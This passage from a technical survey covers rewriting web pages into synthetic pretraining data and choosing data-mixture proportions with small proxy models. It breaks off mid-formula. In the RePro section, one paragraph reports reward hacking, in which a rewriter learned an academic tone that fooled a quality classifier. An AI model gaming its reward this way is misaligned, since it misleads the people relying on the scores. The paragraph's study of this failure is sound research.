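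Niklaus and colleagues later gave REWIRE's prompt to their five Gemma generators. Their student scored 13.29 with the smallest generator, 13.73 with the 1-billion-parameter one and 14.58 with the 4-billion-parameter one. It scored slightly lower with the two largest, at 14.33 and 14.24. This harder prompt therefore needed a larger generator than the math prompt did, but the benefit of size still leveled off well below 70 billion parameters.

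That test used good source pages, while REWIRE is mainly meant to rescue poor ones. With poor pages, Niklaus and colleagues compared only the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter generators, and only on easier prompts. The larger generator did better on tutorials, about the same on continuations, and about a point worse on summaries and frequently asked questions. Across good and poor pages, its largest gain over the smaller one, from 13.73 to 14.79, came from continuing good pages. Continuations require new content, so this is some evidence that a stronger generator helps when the task goes beyond rephrasing.

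*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) applied the harder method to ordinary web pages, most of which DCLM's filter would reject, and replaced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. A student with 400 million parameters scored 19.0 without rewrites, 19.9 with Qwen3's rewrites and 20.1 with the rewrites released by the REWIRE team. The smaller generator therefore achieved about four-fifths of the gain, even though the released rewrites had the advantage of coming from a separate set of pages. However, the student was small, and a larger one might absorb more of the knowledge that a 70-billion-parameter model adds.

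### Training a model to rewrite

Yu and Xiong's method, RePro, uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite pages. They used either OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters or Qwen3 with 4 billion. The model writes eight versions of a page and receives a reward for each. Training then makes versions whose reward is above the average of the eight more probable, and the rest less probable.

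The reward has four parts:

reward = 3 × (quality of the rewrite − quality of the page) + meaning + structure + length

A 1.5-billion-parameter model called DataMan grades the quality of both texts on a scale up to 5, considering things like coherence and focus. The other parts are each worth 1 or 0:

- Meaning earns 1 if BERTScore, a measure based on embeddings, puts the similarity of the two texts at 0.65 or more.
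- Structure earns 1 if a language model judges that the rewrite has kept the format, so that a list remains a list.
- Length earns 1 if the rewrite is no more than 1.25 times as long as the page.

Suppose DataMan gives the forum post about the rain barrel a 3. A tidy paragraph that drops the advertisement and keeps the figures might get a 5 and pass all three checks, for a reward of 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. A long article about garden irrigation might also get a 5, but if it failed the checks on meaning and length, its reward would be 7. An exact copy of the post would earn a reward of 3. If the average reward for the eight versions were 7.5, training would make the tidy paragraph more probable and the other two less probable.

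Without the three checks, the rewriter quickly learned to get high grades from DataMan, but its texts became longer and drifted from their sources. The 400-million-parameter student then scored 19.5, slightly below the 19.8 it got when Qwen3 rewrote the pages without special training. With all four parts of the reward, it scored 21.7.

The quality measure also has to be hard to exploit. When Yu and Xiong replaced DataMan with DCLM's fastText classifier, the rewriter learned to write in an academic tone that the classifier rated highly. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. FineWeb-Edu's classifier similarly favors Wikipedia style. A measure that works for selecting existing pages can still fail when a model is trained to write text that scores well on it.

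Imitating a stronger model helped less than training on the reward. Qwen3 fine-tuned on 50,000 rewrites by OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o scored only 19.2. A prompt that described what the reward measures raised the score to 20.3.

The main comparison used students of three sizes. The scores are averages over 22 tests, on the same scale as DCLM's:

| Training text | 400 million | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
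|---|---|---|---|
| Good web pages only | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| With REWIRE's rewrites (70-billion generator) | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| With RePro's rewrites (1-billion generator) | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 |
| With RePro's rewrites (4-billion generator) | 21.7 | 29.9 | 36.3 |

With the 1-billion-parameter rewriter, the relative gains over web pages alone were 14.5 percent for the smallest student, 4.1 percent for the middle one and 3.7 percent for the largest. When Yu and Xiong trained the largest student for 50 percent longer, its gain grew to 4.7 percent. Rewriting 72 billion tokens took 727 GPU-hours, including the time to train the rewriter, while the 70-billion-parameter generator would have needed 63,360.

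RePro's lead over REWIRE is less secure than the table suggests. In Yu and Xiong's tests, the two larger students gained 1.2 and 1.3 points with RePro's 1-billion-parameter rewriter, but only 0.5 and 0.2 with REWIRE's text. Nguyen and colleagues had reported REWIRE gains of 1.0 and 1.3 for students of about the same sizes, after adjusting the share of rewrites for the larger one. A cautious reading is that a specially trained 1-billion-parameter model roughly matches a 70-billion one with about a hundredth of the compute.

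Developers can improve a generator considerably, at least for this task, but most of the improvement came from specifying what a good rewrite is. Starting from the larger Qwen3 model was not consistently better than starting from OLMo 2. A second round of training with the same reward would have limited room to improve, because DataMan already gave its top grade to 60 percent of the trained Qwen3 model's rewrites, compared with 20 percent of the original pages. Further progress would soon require a stricter judge.

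### Adding reasoning and correcting text

Explaining a difficult page should demand more of a model than restating it. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) left each page unchanged and had a model append an expert's thoughts about it. One page contains a polynomial problem with the answer 890. A small model trained on the original page can do little more than memorize that number, but the added text works through the steps that lead to it.

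The generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, its much larger reasoning model. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens of the expanded text scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 19.2 percent for a student trained on the same number of tokens from the original pages. Across five tests, training on the expanded text took a third as many tokens to reach a given performance.

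Some of this gain comes from format. Most of the tests required written-out reasoning and gave no credit if the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the output. The student trained on ordinary pages had much less written-out reasoning in its training data and scored only 26.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing. The result is still impressive, but it probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge between the two students.

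A stronger generator didn't help here either. Thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave better results than thoughts from the 7-billion-parameter model of the same type. Both had learned from R1, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much they benefited from R1's ability. The paper on megadocs also found that inserting reasoning into web pages lowered a student's loss more than rephrasing did, but it warns that copying from a stronger generator is a greater concern with this kind of text.

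Compounding would be easier if students could outperform their generators, and Wang and colleagues report one that did. They further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on text expanded with the generator's thoughts, then fine-tuned it on 350,000 examples from R1. It scored 57.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 53.2 percent for the generator and 50.5 percent for a model that had only the fine-tuning. The added thoughts therefore seem to have helped, but the student also learned directly from R1, so the generator's text alone doesn't account for its lead.

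The evidence is mixed on whether stronger generators, which should make fewer calculation errors, produce students that are better at math. Students' GSM8K scores rose steadily with the size of the Gemma generator. But across the four prompts, students of Qwen3 and SmolLM2 scored about the same, at 11.5 and 11.7, although Qwen3 got 79 percent of its equations right and SmolLM2 57 percent.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Meta researchers Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) tried using a finished model to correct unsafe or low-quality text while the next model, the student, trains. Their method divides documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, the finished model can write a better version, and the student makes several attempts to continue the preceding text. A judge compares these with the original chunk, and training favors the best candidate. Early in training, the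 student learns mainly from the original and the rewrite, because its own attempts are poor. The preceding text is left unchanged even if it is unsafe, so the student also learns to steer away from unsafe text.

This method improved the factuality of an already pretrained student with 1.4 billion parameters by 36.2 percent and its safety by 18.5 percent, compared with continuing ordinary pretraining. Some improvement is unsurprising because the judge rewarded these same qualities.

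Tan and colleagues present the finished model as one from an earlier cycle of self-improvement, but in their experiments the models that rewrote and judged the student's text were newer and much larger than the student. The student was a Llama 2 model, and the other two were a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion. A developer training its best model yet would have only weaker models to do this work, and these experiments don't show whether a weaker model's corrections would still help.

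## Rewriting the same documents many times

A developer who has compute to spare but no fresh text can train on the same documents again, or have a model write several versions of each document and train on those. Each further repeat helps less. By the 2023 formula, repeating a dataset endlessly is worth at most as much as training on 16.4 times that amount of fresh text, and later measurements found a lower value. Chai and Xiong found that the loss in value depends on the number of repeats times the model's size, divided by the amount of unique text. A developer who doubles the model's size can repeat the same text only about half as many times for the same loss in value.

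### Ten copies or ten rewrites

The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared the two options while preparing a model with 1 trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the team trained an early version of the model further on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
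| One rewrite of each document | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewrites of each document | 1 | 28.94% |

A model trained on ten different rewrites of each document scored 5.2 points higher than one trained on the original ten times, but training on a single rewrite ten times was enough to gain 3.6 of those points. Variety can't explain that 3.6-point gain, because both models trained on one fixed text ten times. The rewrite may have stated the facts more clearly, or the rewriting model may have added facts. Moonshot checked that each rewrite matched its source in meaning, but its report doesn't name the rewriting model. The remaining gain of about 1.5 points came from variety, and was measured on only one test.

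Moonshot was cautious with the final training data and rewrote each collection at most twice. The report lists factual errors and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems with rewriting more.

### What a rewrite can add without new facts

A standard objection to repeated rewriting is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of a text can add information about whatever the text describes. If the rewriter learned only from the documents the student will read, its rewrites can't contain information that those documents lack.

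The theorem limits how much information the text contains, but a student extracts only part of that information. A student that has seen the sentence "one good 10 mm shower is 60 liters" from the forum post about the rain barrel ten times can predict it by memorizing the words. If a rewrite asks how much rain would fill the barrel, memorizing doesn't help, and the student has to relate the area of the roof to the rainfall and the volume. Similarly, image recognition models improve when developers train them on blurred or otherwise altered copies of their pictures, even though the copies contain no new information.

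### Joining the rewrites into longer documents

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford measured how much repeated rewriting helps. They trained a student with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, about 164,000 pages from DCLM. They tuned the weight decay and trained for as many epochs as helped, which gave a loss of 3.55 on unseen web pages. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then rewrote every page in the style of Wikipedia, up to 32 times. The loss fell as the number of rewrites per page grew, and leveled off near 3.41 at 32.

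To convert this into data efficiency, the team used a curve fitted to earlier models, loss = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89, where D is the amount of web text. Solving for D at both losses shows that the student without rewrites would have needed about 1.48 times as much web text to reach 3.41. This is a real gain, but an inefficient one, since it took about 3.7 billion tokens of rewrites to match the effect of 96 million fresh tokens.

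Ordinary training shuffles the rewrites, so the student isn't shown that 32 of its documents describe the same thing. Kim and colleagues built "megadocs" in two ways to preserve that connection. The first joins all the rewrites of a page end to end and puts the original page last. The second cuts the original into equal pieces and has the generator write the missing reasoning at each cut. For example, the generator might insert this between the size of the shed roof and the 60 liters: "One millimeter of rain on one square meter is one liter, so 10 millimeters on 6 square meters is 60 liters."

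| 32 generated texts per page | Data efficiency | Gain in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewrites | 1.48 | 5% |
| Joined rewrites | 1.64 | 6% |
| Inserted reasoning | 1.80 | 9% |

The accuracy figures are averages over three tests of science and common sense, measured relative to the student trained only on web pages. The loss advantage of megadocs over separate rewrites grew from 0.02 with four generated texts per page to 0.07 with 32, and the megadoc curves showed less sign of flattening.

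The team suspects the original works best at the end because a rewrite usually has less detail than its source. Predicting the source from the rewrites is therefore harder than the reverse and may teach the student more. Megadocs also let the student train longer before overfitting. With separate rewrites, the best run used the original pages for 16 epochs and drew three-quarters of its training text from the stream containing the rewrites. With either kind of megadoc, the best run used 32 epochs and drew nine-tenths from that stream, for a total of about 64 billion tokens and five times as many training steps. When the researchers trained on megadocs with the settings that suited separate rewrites, some advantage remained, but it no longer grew with the number of rewrites. The best megadoc runs were also at the upper limits of the settings searched, so still longer training might have helped.

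With two joined rewrites per page, adding a separate stream of original pages still lowered the loss from 3.52 to 3.46.

### How good the rewriter has to be

Kim and colleagues used an outside generator because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow an instruction to rewrite a page. In an appendix on self-improvement, they argue that the gains would remain if developers trained the generator on the same text as the student, provided there was enough text. They draw on experiments by Kotha and colleagues in which Llama models learned from rewrites of a few articles. The generator does need some minimum ability, since rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter model helped little and sometimes did harm, while even a 3-billion-parameter model improved by training on its own rewrites.

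The appendix also notes that the larger student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more from the same generator. Each of the three methods reduced the larger student's loss by at least 0.06 more than it reduced the smaller student's.

A more direct test came in October, in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a rewriter for one epoch on 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, then taught it to rewrite using 4,000 sample rewrites by GLM-5.2, a far stronger model. The rewriter rewrote the same 5 billion tokens, and a new student of the same size as the rewriter trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The team did this at four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and counted the compute for rewriting as part of the student's budget. A rewritten token took about two-thirds more compute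 than an original one.

At every student size, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best result from repeating the originals alone. With repetition alone, the final loss began to rise once the compute budget exceeded about three epochs. The best share of rewrites grew with the budget. For the largest student, it was 13 percent with enough compute for three epochs and 71 percent with enough for 24. On exam-style questions, though, repeating the originals was better up to a budget of six epochs.

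This experiment answers the objection from the data processing inequality about as well as an experiment can. The sample rewrites came from outside, but they amounted to only 7 million tokens, too few to carry much knowledge. The results for better rewriters are less encouraging. With rewrites from the 3-billion-parameter model, the 1-billion-parameter student closed at most 22 percent of the gap to the larger student at the best mixture, and at one budget it did slightly worse than before. The stronger rewriter made a big difference only when the student trained entirely on rewrites.

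### Rewriting what the student has not yet learned

None of these rewriters adapt to what the student already knows. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, which updates its rewriters as the student learns. The student trains until it stops improving on a reference set. Reinforcement learning then updates two 1-billion-parameter generators, one that rephrases pages and one that turns them into questions or other exercises. The generators rewrite the whole corpus, and the student resumes training on the old and new text together.

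The reward adds up scores for quality, faithfulness to the source and influence, with influence weighted three times as heavily as the others. Influence estimates how much a rewrite would teach the current student:

influence = loss of the student on the rewrite − loss of the student on the rewrite after brief training on the reference set

Training a separate copy of the student on every candidate rewrite would take far too much compute, so the method instead measures how much training on the reference set helps the student predict each rewrite. For a small training step, the benefit is about the same in both directions, so a rewrite that becomes easier to predict should also help the student with the reference set.

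Yu and Xiong express the results as the amount of fresh text, read once, that would give the same average score on nine benchmarks:

| Student | Original text | Value when repeated | Value with SynPro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion tokens | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 3.4 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6 |
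| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

These ratios are much larger than the 1.80 for megadocs, mostly, I suspect, because of the yardstick.

Kim and colleagues measured loss on web text, while SynPro's figures come from benchmark scores, which hardly improve once a small student has seen enough text. Increasing the fresh tokens from 48.0 to 61.2 billion raised the 400-million-parameter student's average score only from 51.2 to 51.3 percent. At that point, a score difference of a few tenths of a percentage point can appear equivalent to billions of additional fresh tokens.

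The influence reward's reference set is FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so the reward may favor text that resembles test questions. At 1.1 billion parameters, the SynPro student scored 55.8 percent, and one trained on 56.8 billion fresh tokens scored 55.6. But the SynPro student was 5 points ahead on CommonsenseQA and 3 points behind on HellaSwag, the same pattern Niklaus and colleagues found with question-like rewrites. Format doesn't explain all of SynPro's benefit, since SynPro also lowered the loss on unseen DCLM pages to 2.77, from 2.86 with repetition.

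The share of the generator's question-and-answer texts that were faithful to their sources rose from 35 percent before reinforcement learning to 96 percent afterward. The 5.2-fold ratio fell most, to 2.1, without the faithfulness reward. It fell to 2.7 without the influence reward and to 2.8 when earlier rewrites were discarded after each round.

Yu and Xiong also replaced the outside generator with their own 400-million-parameter model, after training it to follow instructions, and the ratio was still 4.8. That model is smaller than the Llama model whose rewrites were useless in Kotha and colleagues' experiments, so whether a rewriter is good enough seems to depend on its training as well as its size. Outside models still judged quality and faithfulness. The loop stopped helping after three rounds.

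### How far a fixed corpus stretches

Several teams have tried to put a number on the limit. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the form of the 2023 repetition formula but let its constant R\* vary:

R\* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ

D is the amount of original text, N is the number of parameters, and K, ρ and σ are constants fitted separately for repetition and for paraphrasing. R\* is the most that unlimited extra training can add, as a multiple of the original text, so a corpus can never be worth more than D(1 + R\*). Both exponents are negative, which means that the ceiling drops as the student grows and as it gets more text per parameter. With 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give roughly these values of R\*:

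| Student | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

The low ceiling in the last row would make paraphrasing useless for any model a developer would want to release, but it probably reflects the training mixture more than the paraphrases themselves. The largest student tested had 600 million parameters. The team also trained on each original page only once, however many paraphrases it added, so with 16 paraphrases the originals made up only a small part of the training text. Kim and colleagues repeated the originals and tuned their share, while Roberts and colleagues also tuned the share. Both teams found that rewrites helped larger students.

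Roberts and colleagues also trained a student with 22 billion parameters, this time on plenty of fresh text mixed with rewrites by SmolLM2. Their scaling law, fitted to much smaller runs, predicted that 32 percent rewrites would be best, and it was the best of the four shares they tried. It is close to the 30 percent that Kang and colleagues found. The student's loss was 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 without rewrites.

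That is imperfect evidence against the forecast for models above 7 billion parameters. A third of the improvement came from computer code, one of the 16 kinds of test text. SmolLM2 had been trained on code, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. The rewrites made no difference on ordinary web pages from C4. Some of the gain therefore came from knowledge outside the corpus, which a developer would not get by rewriting a fixed corpus with a model trained on it.

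The best-known plateau is an extrapolation, which makes it weaker evidence than it sounds. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, reported that gains from synthetic data diminish after about 300 billion tokens. They combined ideas from several mathematical documents into new problems, had language models answer them, and continued training existing Llama models on the results. Their largest run used 4.5 billion tokens, so the reported plateau is at almost 70 times the largest amount they tested. The fitted curves also predict that at 4 trillion tokens the 3-billion-parameter model would score 84.4 percent on MATH and the 8-billion-parameter model 83.2 percent. It is implausible that a smaller model would overtake a larger one from the same family, which suggests that the curves don't hold that far out.

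The student's size also limits how low its loss can go, so some apparent limits of the text are limits of a single small model. Kim and colleagues tested this with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that a very large ensemble trained only on the original 200 million tokens would reach a loss of 3.31, lower than any single student reached with rewrites or megadocs. Adding generated text lowered the ensemble's estimated limit by at least 0.12. On the team's own curve, that is equivalent to almost three times as much web text as the single student had, although running many models at once takes correspondingly more compute.

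## Setting the proportions of the data mixture with small models

After filtering and rewriting its text, a developer still has to decide how much of the training run to devote to web pages, code, research papers and other sources. In the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) state the problem in two steps: training a model on the mixture given by any shares k₁ to kₙ that are zero or more and add up to 1, then finding the shares whose model has the lowest loss on held-out text.

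Testing a mixture directly takes a full training run, and there are far too many possible mixtures to test them all. If each domain's share of the data is set in steps of 10 percent, three domains can be mixed in 66 ways, and 17 domains in more than 5 million. Developers therefore either follow a simple rule or rely on small proxy models.

### Rules that need no training

Temperature sampling is a compromise between giving every domain the same share of the mixture and giving each a share proportional to its size. It raises each proportional share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If web pages make up 90 percent of a corpus and Wikipedia 10 percent, a T of 2 gives shares of 75 and 25 percent. Developers of multilingual models often use this method to give rarer languages a larger share.

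Giving every source an equal share of the mixture can overuse small sources. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape et al., 2025) uses Dolma, an open dataset with 440 billion tokens of RefinedWeb pages but only 3.7 billion of Wikipedia. Dividing a run of 1.6 trillion tokens equally among 17 such sources would repeat Wikipedia about 25 times. A rule called UniMax prevents this by capping the number of epochs, or passes through each source, and otherwise keeping the shares as equal as possible. With a cap of two epochs, Wikipedia would supply 7.4 billion tokens and larger sources would make up the difference.

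### Raising the share of text a model can still learn

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set each domain's share of the mixture according to where a small proxy model had a higher loss than a reference model. They first trained the reference model, which had 280 million parameters, on a default mixture. They then trained a proxy of the same size and compared the two models' losses on each domain during the proxy's training.

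The comparison is needed because a high loss alone doesn't mean that a domain deserves more training. Some text is unpredictable for any model. But if the proxy has a loss of 3.0 on code and the reference model has 2.6, a model of that size can evidently do better. DoReMi calls the difference of 0.4 the excess loss, and its objective is

min over θ, max over α, of Σ αᵢ × (proxy's loss on domain i − reference model's loss on domain i)

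Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters and αᵢ for the share of domain i. The maximum puts all the weight on the domain where the proxy lags most, and the minimum trains the proxy to close that gap. In practice the shares shift gradually. At each step, the program multiplies every share by an amount that grows with the excess loss λᵢ, then rescales the shares to add up to 1:

new αᵢ ∝ old αᵢ × e^(λᵢ)

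Suppose three domains start with equal shares and the excess losses are 0.3 for web pages, 0.1 for code and 0 for papers. After one step, the shares are 39.1, 32.0 and 28.9 percent. The program also blends in a little of the equal mixture so that no domain disappears. It counts the excess loss as zero for any token that the proxy predicts better than the reference model does. The final shares are averages over all steps. The developer then discards the proxy and trains the large model on those shares in the ordinary way.

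Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a dataset of 22 domains whose makers had set the shares by judgment. DoReMi raised the share of Common Crawl pages from 11 to 61 percent and cut arXiv papers from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new shares scored 6.5 points higher on five tests, mostly of question answering, than one trained on the original shares, and reached that model's final score 2.6 times sooner. Training the two small models took 8 percent as much compute as training the large one.

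The large model also predicted all 22 domains better, including those that had lost most of their text. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and learns little from very unpredictable text, so the mixture can include less of both and more text that also helps the model with other domains.

A bigger proxy didn't always produce better shares. The large model's average loss across domains was 1.40 with shares from the 280-million-parameter proxy, 1.53 with shares from a 70-million-parameter proxy, 1.54 with shares from a 1-billion-parameter proxy, and 1.64 with the Pile's own shares. The shares from the largest proxy favored OpenWebText, a different collection of web pages. Xie and colleagues suspect that DoReMi's way of training the proxy works less well at that size.

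They also ran the method in rounds on a dataset with eight domains, training each new reference model on the previous round's shares. The first round's shares did about as well as equal shares, and the second's did about as well as shares other researchers had tuned directly on the tests. The shares had settled by the second round, with almost no change in the third.

### Predicting untested mixtures from many small runs

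*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single proxy with hundreds of tiny proxy models. The researchers assumed that mixtures keep the same ranking across model sizes and training lengths, which they call rank invariance. If that holds, even a proxy far too small to be useful itself can show which of two mixtures is better.

RegMix drew 512 random mixtures of the 17 Pile domains that remain available, with shares loosely based on each domain's size. It trained a separate 1-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of each mixture and measured the model's loss on web pages. It then fitted a regression to predict that loss from the 17 shares. The regression can score a million untested mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time. RegMix averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the result.

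An invented example with three domains shows what the regression does. Suppose a developer trains six proxies and measures each one's loss on the same held-out text:

| Web pages | Code | Papers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.56 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.98 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.48 |

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, recommend a formula that statisticians have long used for recipes and chemical blends. It has one term for each ingredient and one for each pair. The first three runs give the single terms directly. If web pages and code simply averaged out, half of each would give a loss of 3.50, but the measured loss is 3.00. The product of the two shares is 0.25, so the coefficient for that pair is (3.00 − 3.50) / 0.25 = −2.0. The other two pairs each come to −1.2. With w,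 c and p for the shares of web pages, code and papers, the fitted formula is

loss = 3.00w + 4.00c + 3.56p − 2.0wc − 1.2wp − 1.2cp

The formula's lowest value is 2.87, at 70 percent web pages, 20 percent code and 10 percent papers. None of the six proxies was trained on this mixture. Code makes up a fifth of it, even though code is the worst of the three domains by itself. Without the pair terms, the formula's lowest value would have been at 100 percent web pages.

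For 17 domains, the formula has 153 coefficients, and a developer needs more runs than that because real losses are noisy. Mao and Du fitted a version without the weakest terms to RegMix's published results and found the same pattern as in the example: research papers, legal texts and code looked unhelpful by themselves but combined well with web pages.

They also estimate that about 350 well-chosen mixtures could replace RegMix's 512 random ones. But they generated the simulated data behind this estimate from their own fitted formula, so the real saving may be smaller.

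Other researchers have proposed data mixing laws, which use a fixed formula to predict loss from each domain's share of the mixture, much as a scaling law predicts it from model size. Liu and colleagues are skeptical of the simpler laws. In their 512 runs, the loss on a set of math problems followed that set's share of the mixture fairly closely, but the loss on most domains depended too much on the other domains' shares for a simple law to fit. They instead predicted loss with an ensemble of decision trees, which doesn't assume a formula.

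To test rank invariance, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on random mixtures of 25 billion tokens. These models' average benchmark scores ranged from 43.7 to 47.9, so the mixture clearly matters. The regression's ranking by web-page loss correlated 0.97 with the actual one. The team then compared mixtures from several methods at the same size, using a slightly different set of tests:

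| Mixture | Average score | Operations needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's own shares | 45.1 | None |
| Web pages only | 46.8 | None |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 3.7 × 10^19 |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 3.5 × 10^18 |

Training on web pages alone, which requires no search over mixtures, gave about three-quarters of RegMix's gain over the Pile's own proportions. It also matched DoReMi, though that comparison may be unfair because Liu and colleagues reused DoReMi's published proportions after dropping the unavailable domains. RegMix and DoReMi mainly corrected a mixture that had too little web text.

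### Searching in rounds

Unlike the Pile, a web crawl doesn't come with labeled domains, so in *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) had to create domains before they could weight them. They turned each page into an embedding and grouped the pages by meaning into 1,000 clusters. They had Nemotron-340B, a large language model, grade 1 million texts for overall quality, educational and informational value, and advertising, then trained small fastText classifiers to predict its grades. They kept the 240 clusters that scored well enough and merged similar ones into about 20 groups.

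The search ran in three rounds. In the first, the team trained proxies with 350 million parameters on 64 random mixtures and fitted a regression to the results. They then drew 32 new mixtures from those with the best predicted results, trained proxies on them and refitted the regression. The final round added 16 more. Unlike RegMix, which trains many of its proxies on poor mixtures, this approach used its later runs to test promising ones. Every proxy started from an already trained model, so the search applied to the later part of pretraining.

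A 1-billion-parameter model trained further on CLIMB's mixture averaged 60.4 percent on six tests, compared with 59.4 for RegMix, 59.2 for DoReMi and 57.9 for a random mixture. CLIMB had used practice questions from three of the tests to guide its search for a mixture. Its lead over RegMix was 1.2 points on those three and 0.9 on the others, so most of the benefit extended to tests that the search had not used.

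Dividing the runs into rounds differently made only a small difference. The score was 60.1 both when the team put nearly all the runs into the first round and when they used four rounds. Doubling the number of proxies raised the score to 61.1.

Diao and colleagues then applied the method to Nemotron-CC and the corpus behind Hugging Face's SmolLM models. They released the result as ClimbMix, a dataset of 400 billion tokens. A model trained on it outscored models trained on the same number of tokens from other open datasets. For this dataset they trained the student from scratch, and the best mixture was more evenly spread than when they continued training an existing model. A model that already has broad knowledge can apparently benefit from a narrower mixture.

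### Asking a language model which sources are useful

Held and colleagues tried to avoid most of these training runs by having a language model estimate each source's value. In their method, Model Estimated Data Utility, the model reads sample questions from each benchmark and describes text that would help with them. It then uses these descriptions to judge a small sample of the training data.

A second method, UtiliMax, turns the judgments into shares. It borrows from portfolio theory, in which an investor weighs expected returns against the risk of depending on too few assets. UtiliMax favors sources with high estimated value and caps the number of epochs as UniMax does. It also adds a penalty for concentration, which makes it harder for a mistaken estimate to fill the mixture with one kind of text. The penalty is the number of sources times the sum of the squared shares, so with 17 sources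 it ranges from 1 for equal shares to 17 for a single source.

The language model's estimates of each source's value led to mixtures about as good as those based on direct measurements, which required training a separate proxy on each of the 17 sources. Producing the estimates with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took about 3 × 10^17 operations, while one proxy run took 6 × 10^19. A language model's judgment can thus replace at least some of the proxy training, though a mixture chosen from descriptions of benchmark questions may improve benchmark scores more than general ability.

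### Getting more from each proxy

*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each proxy run by recording the loss throughout training instead of only at the end. It fits a regression that predicts the loss a little later in training from the current step, mixture and loss. A developer can use these predictions to change the mixture during the large run.

With five such changes, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 48.44 over 13 tests, compared with 47.41 for RegMix's fixed mixture. A version with 128 proxies, a quarter as many, averaged 48.15. Both versions used the large model's actual losses to choose each change. Planning the whole schedule in advance worked slightly less well.

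*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single proxy model and adjusts the shares by gradient descent. A source's share rises when the parameter updates from training on it also lower the loss on held-out text, and falls when they raise it. The search took 1.3 GPU-hours, while RegMix took about 550 times as many. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the resulting mixture gave the best average result of the methods compared.

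Another approach is to merge trained models instead of training a new proxy for each mixture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, train one model for each dataset, all from the same starting point, and then average their parameters:

θ_mix = k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … + kₙθₙ

Each θᵢ is all the parameters of the model trained on dataset i, and kᵢ is that dataset's share of the mixture. To approximate a model trained on 70 percent web pages and 30 percent code, the developer averages the parameters of the web model and the code model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Testing another mixture then requires only another average and a round of benchmarks.

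Merging works only while the models stay close to their common starting point. In the experiments, training changed the parameters by about 10 percent. Half of each model's training text also came from a shared general dataset, and the merged models ranked mixtures much less accurately without it.

Li and colleagues checked the rankings against 96 models trained on real mixtures of 50 billion tokens each. Merging seven models, which took about 211 billion training tokens, gave a correlation of 0.81. Training 112 separate proxies on a similar number of tokens gave only 0.53, and reaching 0.82 with those proxies took 1,344 billion tokens.

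### A mixture tuned for coding

Poolside used small proxy models to set the mixture for its released model Laguna XS.2. It had chosen the shares for the earlier Laguna M.1 by hand and found that the best small datasets were repeated too often, while other sources received too much or too little of the token budget. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside then built AutoMixer, which trains about 60 proxies with 0.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. The proxies' mixtures combine more than 50 groups of data in proportions that vary randomly around a hand-made mixture.

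Separate regressions predict the scores for coding, mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. AutoMixer then looks for the mixture x with the highest value of

Σ wⱼ fⱼ(x) − λ × KL(x ‖ x₀)

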